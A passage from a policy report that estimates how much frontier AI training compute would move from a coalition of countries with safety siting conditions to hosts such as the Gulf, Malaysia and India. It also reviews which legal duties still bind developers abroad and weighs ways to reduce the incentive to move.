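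Members could have more to lose if European governments became more ambitious. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which Europe raises its share of global AI compute from 5% to 15% by 2031. With a world total of 100 GW, the extra share would be 10 GW. Most of that capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, so developers could still change their plans for much of it in 2027.

A wide coalition would put far more capacity at risk. If it announced its conditions at the start of 2027, most American sites due to open before 2029 would already be under way, because projects there take about two years from approval to first power. At 14 GW a year, the world would add 28 GW over 2029 and 2030 combined. The United States would get 14 to 20 GW of that, depending on its share, of which 4.7 to 13.4 GW would be for frontier training.

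If half of the low total in the table and four-fifths of the high total were still uncommitted, the other members would add 0.5 to 4 GW. Developers could therefore still build 5.2 to 17.4 GW of the wide coalition's capacity elsewhere.

### What the hosts could take

**The Gulf.** Patel and colleagues forecast 6 GW for the Middle East. About 1 GW of that is already running, and Stargate UAE accounts for another 1 GW. That leaves 4 GW, much of it for ordinary cloud services or inference. The estimate assumes that a displaced developer could find 500 MW to 2.5 GW, including any capacity the Gulf states built for it in time.

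Limits on chip exports should not reduce this further under present policy. American companies' reported share of the UAE quota is 400,000 chips a year, enough for 2.4 GW between 2028 and 2030. Approvals for American-owned sites in Qatar and for Humain in Saudi Arabia bring the total to about 2.9 GW. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the UAE quota reportedly runs only to 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. The exemption that BIS has since granted to eight American companies has no annual limit.

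**Malaysia and India.** Malaysia already has at least one site big enough for large training runs. Epoch AI puts DayOne Nusajaya in Johor at 473 MW, more than all of Khazna's Emirati data centres combined. The flow to such sites depends mainly on how much capacity their current tenants would give up. The estimate is 200 MW to 1 GW for Malaysia and 100 MW to 1 GW for India, where the largest campuses may not be ready before about 2030. Current rules set no chip limit for an American developer in either country.

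Countries not in the table could also be hosts. Egan describes a planned 4.75 GW cluster in Brazil, for example, but its first phase is only 54 MW.

### Three cases

The light conditions consist of reporting duties and the cheaper security works. Together they would cost almost $190 million for a 100 MW site, or about 2% of its value. The strict conditions also delay the opening by a year, which raises the cost to about $730 million.

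Nobody has measured how many developers would leave under light or strict conditions, so the estimate assumes that light conditions would drive out 2% to 10% of uncommitted capacity and strict conditions 20% to 50%. The upper figure is probably too high for a wide coalition, because Abu Dhabi and Johor could replace Texas less well than Texas could replace Finland.

Some of the lost projects would not be built anywhere. Others would move to a host country with so little spare power that they would displace another project instead of adding capacity. The estimate assumes that developers would want to replace 50% to 90% of the lost capacity abroad. That range roughly spans the 45% leakage in the Californian electricity model and the near-complete shift of investment in the study of European companies in Africa. In the estimate, developers that want to move but cannot find a site stay and comply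 with the conditions.

All figures are in megawatts at the end of 2030 unless marked otherwise. They are more precise than the evidence justifies, so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| | Narrow coalition, light conditions | Narrow coalition, one-year delay | Wide coalition, one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions (low to high)** | | | |
| Uncommitted frontier capacity | 500 to 4,000 | 500 to 4,000 | 5,200 to 17,400 |
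| Share driven out | 2% to 10% | 20% to 50% | 20% to 50% |
| Share of that wanted abroad | 50% to 90% | 50% to 90% | 50% to 90% |
| Preferred hosts | US 80%, Gulf 10%, Malaysia 5%, India 5% | US 80%, Gulf 10%, Malaysia 5%, India 5% | Gulf 60%, Malaysia 20%, India 20% |
| Power limit, Gulf | 500 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Power limit, Malaysia | 200 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,000 |
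| Power limit, India | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Chip limit | Gulf 2,900; others none | Gulf 2,900; others none | Gulf 2,900; others none |
| **Results (low to high)** | | | |
| Flow to the US | 4 to 288 | 40 to 1,440 | Member |
| Flow to the Gulf | Under 1 to 36 | 5 to 180 | 312 to 2,500 |
| Flow to Malaysia | Under 1 to 18 | 3 to 90 | 104 to 1,000 |
| Flow to India | Under 1 to 18 | 3 to 90 | 100 to 1,000 |
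| Total flow | 5 to 360 | 50 to 1,800 | 516 to 4,500 |
| Lost and not replaced | 5 to 40 | 50 to 200 | 520 to 870 |
| Leakage rate | 50% to 90% | 50% to 90% | 50% to 84% |

A narrow coalition with light conditions might lose no frontier training compute. Developers do not move frontier training in amounts as small as 5 MW, so the low figure represents a one-in-forty chance that a single 200 MW site moves. The high figure represents about two such sites.

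A year's delay is much more serious for a narrow coalition. In the high case, its members lose 2,000 MW, or 40% of the frontier capacity they would otherwise have. The United States gains 1,440 MW, less than 3% of the 50 GW it may have by 2030. The Gulf gains less than the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

In the high case for a wide coalition, developers would want to move about 7,800 MW, but the hosts have room for only 4,500 MW, so under the three-limit rule the flow is 4,500 MW. The other 3,300 MW stays in member countries and meets the conditions. The flow is still more than twice the largest flow from a narrow coalition, even though the leakage rate is slightly lower.

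The rates deserve little confidence, because for a narrow coalition they are just the assumption about how much lost capacity developers would replace abroad. The estimate also leaves out growth by foreign rivals and workload swaps between existing sites, which could be large if the conditions applied only to training runs.

The table counts a site that opens a year late as kept. But under a wide coalition, American sites due in 2030 would not open until 2031, so at the end of 2030 the United States could be missing 2.3 to 6.7 GW of frontier training capacity even if no developer left. At that date, the members could be missing more capacity because of delays than because of leakage.

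### Which assumption matters most

The table below starts from the midpoint of every range and changes one assumption at a time. The midpoint flow is about 550 MW for a narrow coalition with a year's delay and 2,600 MW for a wide one.

| Assumption changed from low to high | Total flow, narrow coalition (MW) | Total flow, wide coalition (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted frontier capacity | 120 to 980 | 1,270 to 2,650 |
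| Share driven out | 320 to 790 | 1,580 to 2,650 |
| Share wanted abroad | 390 to 710 | 1,980 to 2,650 |
| Power limits in the Gulf, Malaysia and India | No change | 800 to 2,770 |

For a narrow coalition, the result depends most on how much its members would have built without the conditions. The electricity supply in the Gulf, Malaysia and India makes no difference, because so few developers would move there. For a wide coalition, the result depends most on that supply. Three of the four ranges stop at 2,650 MW because the hosts can take no more. If the world had 200 GW of AI capacity in 2030 instead of 100 GW, far more developers might want to leave, but the flow would barely rise unless the hosts also built faster.

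**Chip licensing.** Easier licensing would add little to the flow because power would run out before chips, but tighter licensing could reduce it substantially. If the US ended the UAE exemption and did not extend the quota beyond 2027, the remaining published approvals for the Gulf would cover about 470 MW, and the highest flow from a wide coalition would fall from 4,500 to about 2,500 MW. If BIS also ended American companies' exemption in Malaysia and refused them licences, the highest flow would fall further, to about 1,500 MW.

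SemiAnalysis's forecast for the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule suggests where the chips would go instead. The firm expected the rule to threaten large projects in Johor, India, Brazil and the Middle East, but not necessarily to reduce total chip shipments, because companies would build more in the countries the rule favoured. Many of those favoured countries would be members of a wide coalition.

If a longer war in the Gulf kept the region's free capacity at 500 MW, the highest flow from a wide coalition would fall to 2,500 MW, about the same as under tighter licensing. The war would have little effect on the flow from a narrow coalition, because its developers could go to Texas instead.

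But the war could also reduce how much compute members have to lose. According to Latitude Media, the Emirati fund MGX is a major investor in both the American Stargate project and the planned French campus. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, summarising its analysis from April 2026, warns that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, although it probably would not derail data-centre construction worldwide. If MGX withdrew from France, the campus might never open, with or without siting conditions.

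**An American tax on overseas sites.** A tax of about 22% would cancel a developer's gain from moving from the United States to the UAE to avoid the strict conditions. If it also covered rented sites, it could stop most of the flow from a wide coalition. With a narrow coalition, it would redirect at most 360 MW from the Gulf, Malaysia and India to the United States. It would have a larger effect on the coalition members' own plans, several of which depend on American companies.

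### Could the Gulf rival the United States?

Egan warned in July 2025 that, without adequate safeguards, non-democratic countries with capital and energy could surpass America's computing capacity. She also warned that, if American power shortages continued, US companies would build abroad and "hollow out America's compute advantage". She did not say this would happen by 2030, and she was concerned with power shortages and slow permits rather than safety conditions. But a year's delay from a safety review could have a similar effect on where a developer builds.

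The announced Gulf projects that Egan lists total 13.1 GW, about a quarter of the 50 GW that Epoch AI considers plausible for the United States by 2030. They include a 5 GW campus in the UAE, a 6.6 GW target for Humain by 2034 and a separate 1.5 GW site in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States alone to exceed 9 GW by 2029, though only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

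Leakage would not close the gap with the United States. If the Middle East were on course for 6 GW without a coalition, and leakage added the full 2.5 GW from the high case, it would have 8.5 GW, or 17% of the American figure. The total would probably be lower, because some displaced developers would use buildings already counted in the 6 GW. American power shortages would have to become much worse for the Gulf to overtake the United States by 2030.

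The Gulf could come closer to rivalling the United States in the size of a single training run. Epoch AI expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system will need about 9 GW. The 2.5 GW in the high case would be too small for such a run. The UAE's planned 5 GW campus could support one at the lower end of Epoch AI's range if the UAE finished the whole campus by then, connected its sites and gave them all to one developer.

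## Would a move escape oversight, and what could reduce the incentive to move?

Moving a training run out of a coalition frees a developer from only some of its legal duties. Duties tied to the site, such as admitting inspectors, no longer apply, but those tied to the company that trains the model, the market where it sells the model, or the chips it uses can still apply if it trains in Abu Dhabi or Johor.

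Suppose an American developer trains a model in Britain under siting conditions, then moves its next training run to Abu Dhabi. British inspectors can't enter the new data centre, and the British government can no longer halt the run. But the developer still has to report to California and, if it sells the model in the EU, meet European rules. It also now depends on American export terms for its chips.

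### Duties that follow the developer

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition doesn't mention where the computers are. Abilene's 100,000 chips could do that much computing in about a week, assuming each can perform 5 quadrillion operations a second and training uses 35% of that. The law's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by doing part of the work abroad.

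Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. Normally every three months, they must send the state's emergency office summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

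Moving to Abu Dhabi would change none of this. But California's law does not require notice before a training run, and it does not provide for site inspections or orders to halt a run. It is also weak on theft. Developers have to describe how they protect unreleased models, but they choose the measures themselves. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model in the Gulf without triggering a report.

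New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Most commercial models will meet that test because New Yorkers use them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) suggests that the limit could protect the law from challenges under the constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to regulate commerce beyond their borders. California's law has no such limit, so it reaches further but may be easier to challenge. New York's final text requires incident reports within 72 hours but, as MultiState notes, leaves out the independent audits that were in earlier drafts.

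Illinois kept independent audits in its AI law. Large developers must undergo audits by third parties instead of relying only on their own reports, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The audits are annual and start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions rules on auditors' access. To enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi, an auditor would still need the consent of its owner, and perhaps of the Emirati government.

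### Duties tied to the market, the chip and the cloud company

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If a model could pose systemic risks, its provider has to evaluate it, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before the model goes on the market.

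Another article of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. A siting condition would require similar notice of a training run. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from sale, but it has no power to stop the training. A company that kept a powerful model for its own use outside Europe would probably escape the Act altogether.

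American export rules apply to chips and mostly control who uses them. For example, Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the November rule on remote access is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. The rule sets no safety test for an American company's model. It also withdrew a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, which was part of the abandoned Diffusion Rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. That control was the closest American export law had come to attaching a duty to the model itself.

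A government could also regulate the company that runs the data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of very large customers, check what those customers report, and cut off those that break the rules. The proposal focuses on the company rather than the location of its buildings, so an American duty on Microsoft could in principle cover a Microsoft site in Johor, though it would not cover one that G42 owns.

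Cloud companies can probably tell from data they already collect whether a customer is training a model and how much computing it has used. But without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot confirm that it ran a particular safety evaluation. When a developer owns its data centre, no independent party monitors what it does there. Heim and colleagues think regulators may then need to inspect the site directly, which they cannot do once the training has moved to another country.

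### The rules in Abu Dhabi and Johor

Both hosts are subject to some rules. G42 says its data centres follow a set of controls called the Regulated Technology Environment. The head of its cloud company Core42, Talal Al Kaissi, said the controls come from an assurance agreement between governments, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He said they cover both the physical diversion of chips and access to the computers, and would continue after the United States upgraded the UAE's export status.

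According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 locks down its buildings and buys hardware only from Western countries. It also keeps its AI computers physically separate from security cameras and cooling systems, so that an attacker cannot use a weakness in one to reach the other. The voluntary framework that G42 proposed in February 2026 would add cryptographic tracking of chips and checks on their users, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026).

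G42's controls overlap with a siting condition on security, because measures that protect chips from theft and servers from break-ins also make a model harder to steal. But the published descriptions of these controls do not mention tests for dangerous abilities, notice of training runs or a power to halt a run. The controls focus on keeping out unapproved customers, and an approved customer such as OpenAI could apparently train whatever it liked.

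Independent enforcement would also be difficult because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 may not welcome foreign inspectors either, since it built its secure systems partly to keep foreign governments out. According to Semafor, those systems originated in the UAE's concern that a 2018 American law, which allows investigators to demand customer data held abroad, threatened its sovereignty.

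The United States could ask for more when G42's exemption ends in April 2027 by making safety reporting a condition of renewal. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that BIS approves Emirati companies case by case, considering American security and foreign policy as well as each company's compliance record. But the demand that G42 become American or seek new approval is a 17-word clause in a rule of about 5,000 words, and export-control experts told EnterpriseAM for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they did not know whether to take it seriously. Only the United States has this leverage, so it would not help a narrow coalition.

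The Malaysian government plans to require data centres by law to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many graphics processors they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that only chips under American export controls would have to be declared, and that the government expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Until then, a developer that moved to Johor to avoid reporting would escape more of it than the minister's announcement suggests.

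The information would also be incomplete. The trade ministry does not yet have details of data centres' customers in China. An analyst told The Straits Times that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that operators that only rent out space may not know who uses the computers. *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that electricity use is a poor way to count chips. For example, processors that draw 25 MW could be about 36,000 H100s at 700 watts each or 25,000 newer B200s at 1,000 watts each. The minister did not say whether officials would inspect sites or record serial numbers.

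His main concern is that companies import chips legally and then ship them elsewhere. If a company bought chips for its own use in a Malaysian data centre, he said, he could not see what law the government would use to investigate it (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). A frontier developer's training run would fit that description. Yet Malaysia can act quickly when the US names a company. After the US blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities in November, the trade ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

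The table shows what would remain of each siting condition if an American developer moved to one of these hosts and still sold its model in Europe.

| Siting condition | Closest duty after the move | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report the number of chips | American export records; Malaysia's planned disclosures | Coalition members may not see the figures |
| Give notice of a large run | EU notice at 10²⁵ operations | Applies only if the company plans to sell in Europe |
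| Admit inspectors | Export-control checks on chips | No check of training logs |
| Meet a security standard | G42's controls; the developer's own framework; EU cybersecurity duties | No common standard for the site |
| Test the latest model before a large run | EU and Californian risk assessments | No outside test before the run begins |
| Halt a run on government orders | None | The whole power |

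A foreign rival that grew in the American developer's place would have fewer of these duties, especially if it did not sell in Europe or the United States.

### Would strict rules drive developers away?

Companies have often warned that regulation would drive AI training abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites OpenAI's warning to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development towards places with little oversight. In a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI also said that companies choose where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and copyright is an unusually favourable case for its argument, because national copyright law generally covers copying inside the country.

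Heim and colleagues share the concern, which they call "regulatory flight". They think the market could shift quite easily if one country acted alone, because customers can already use data centres remotely. Some governments might even compete by offering weak rules, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues also expect malicious actors and high-risk projects to be among those leaving. If they are right, a coalition that lost 10% of its training capacity could lose oversight of far more than 10% of the risk.

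They do not estimate how many developers would go, and they call for research on how far companies would move to avoid oversight. Investors already expect some movement for other reasons. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian bank, think the country could benefit from American cloud companies that face restrictions at home and plan to build abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The bank follows Malaysian builders, and its forecast does not concern safety rules.

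Abiri, a law professor, replies that good regulation need not slow innovation and can attract investment. A British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Companies that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In a survey of institutional investors, 57% named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth in digital assets.

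This evidence does not show that AI developers would stay. The British scheme may have attracted or selected stronger companies, which would have raised more money anyway. A lack of clear legal status can hold back digital assets, whereas a data centre can already operate legally without siting conditions. Abiri also points out that Chinese developers face strict rules, and that Baidu waited about six months for a security assessment of its chatbot. That weakens the claim that China has no regulation, but confirms that requiring approval can cause a long delay.

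Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. The strongest part of his argument concerns how rules are designed. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms introduced company fees and fixed deadlines. If a fixed deadline cut a data-centre approval from twelve months to three, the cost of delay per 100 MW in the Carnegie model would fall by about two-thirds, from $543 million to $178 million. On those figures, slow approvals create a serious risk of regulatory flight, while the risk from reporting requirements is small.

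### Is Gulf capacity American capacity?

People who worry about oversight also disagree about how to view a site in the Gulf. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis and Soliman see it as capacity aligned with the United States, because the chips are American, American companies will use most of them, and American officials set the export terms. On this view, a training run that moved from Texas to Abu Dhabi would stay under US influence.

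Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn democracies against relying too heavily on the Gulf. The war is one reason, and another follows from their point that a government gains bargaining power once a company has sunk capital in its territory. If a company builds its site in Abu Dhabi instead of Britain, the UAE gains that power. The Emirati government could then demand terms of its own, and it would control the police, the power supply and the building.

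The safety value of American influence depends largely on how quickly it could work. Washington can refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but owners in the Carnegie model replace their chips only every four years, while a training run lasts months. Washington could order an American tenant to stop a run if it had a law for that purpose, but it could not count on stopping an Emirati developer that already had its chips. A host country's alignment with the United States therefore protects well against the sale of chips to China, but much less well against a dangerous training run.

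### Five ways to reduce the incentive

Governments can offer developers faster grid connections if they accept conditions, but they could also reduce what a developer gains by leaving. If the coalition is narrow, most of the training compute that moves would go to the United States, where only control over market access or chip supplies could have much effect. A wide coalition would gain more from binding developers directly and bringing other host countries into the coalition.

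**Attaching duties to developers** would reduce the incentive to move, because a company can't avoid a duty that follows it. The strict package costs about $730 million per 100 MW, but only the $150 million for security works is tied to the site. If the reporting and approval duties applied to American developers everywhere, a move to the UAE would save at most that $150 million. In the short-war case, where the American site is worth $170 million more, the developer would stay.

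The United States would have to do this, because most leading developers are American. US state laws already apply the principle to disclosure, but not to approvals. Those laws may not last. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, as Abiri notes, although it did not become law. The main weakness is verification. A developer could promise to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi, but an American official would need the host's cooperation to check. The law would also not cover foreign rivals unless they did business in the United States.

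**Market access could depend on equivalent conditions.** The EU now charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, so a factory gains less by moving abroad. In the modelling studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, charges of this kind reduced mean leakage from 14% to 6%. For AI, a coalition could let companies sell a model in its market only if they had trained it under equivalent conditions, wherever the site was.

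This would also cover training in Texas. If the strict conditions cost a developer about $7 billion at a 1 GW site, that equals about $830 million a year over twelve years at the Carnegie model's discount rate. A developer that expected more than that in annual profit from the coalition's customers would do better to comply than to give them up. A small group of countries might not be worth that much, but the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together probably would be. The EU would have to change the AI Act, which now exempts development before a model goes on sale.

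Compliance would be hard to prove because nobody can examine a finished model and tell how secure the data centre where it was trained was. The coalition would need training records from abroad and auditors it trusted to check them. A developer could also keep its most capable model for internal use and sell Europeans a weaker one. The US government already presses allies to deregulate and might retaliate against their exports.

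Some potential members of a narrow coalition have leverage because they supply chip-making equipment and memory that every AI developer needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor. South Korea could license memory exports on condition that the finished chips went only to sites that met the coalition's conditions, much as American rules still apply to a chip abroad.

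A memory restriction could work within months, once stocks ran out, although the American company Micron also makes this memory and could replace part of the lost supply. A ban on new ASML machines would take years to reduce chip supply, because existing factories would keep running. Either would be a drastic response to missing safety reports. Both would hurt the members' own chip industries and could raise prices for developers that had complied.

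The United States is currently the one pressuring its allies over chip-making equipment. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would impose American controls on allies' equipment if they did not match US restrictions. The bill, which targets China, passed a House committee in 2026. A narrow coalition that tried to use the same equipment as leverage against Texas would confront its main military ally. A wide coalition could use chip exports more easily. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" whose members supply advanced chips only to countries that adopt its oversight standards. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the club kept its technical lead.

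The coalition could admit outside hosts on the same terms. A developer cannot escape the conditions by moving to Abu Dhabi if the UAE applies them too. In the high case for a wide coalition, the flow of compute to outside hosts would fall from 4,500 MW to 2,000 MW if all the Gulf hosts joined, because the remaining hosts, Malaysia and India, have room for only 1,000 MW each. For a narrow coalition, the same step would reduce the flow by at most 180 MW.

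The UAE and India already belong to Pax Silica, and G42's controls and Malaysia's planned disclosures could supply part of the reporting. The Chip Security Act, another bill that Mondaq describes, would require location tracking on exported chips, which would help members check each other's counts. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. But a host could join to get the chips and investment, then enforce the conditions loosely. The risk is greatest where the state has a stake in the operator, as in Saudi Arabia. Members would need the right to send their own inspectors and the power to suspend a host that refused them.

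**Members could phase the conditions in by site size.** Each member could require reporting from sites above, say, 100 MW and the full package only from those above 500 MW. Ordinary cloud sites would face no new costs, and inspectors could concentrate on a few buildings. The largest projects also have the fewest alternative locations. Of the four main outside hosts, only the UAE has a 1 GW training cluster under construction that is projected to be finished before 2030, so a gigawatt project could not easily move.

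A threshold applied to each site gives developers a reason to build just below it. Two 490 MW sites joined by fibre could support a training run of nearly a gigawatt without being subject to the full conditions, and a developer could generate its reinforcement-learning rollouts at dozens of smaller sites. Even a 10 MW site could exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months, although leading models now use far more. Governments could prevent some of this by adding together all the sites a developer uses for one model, but they would need to know about the sites it uses abroad.
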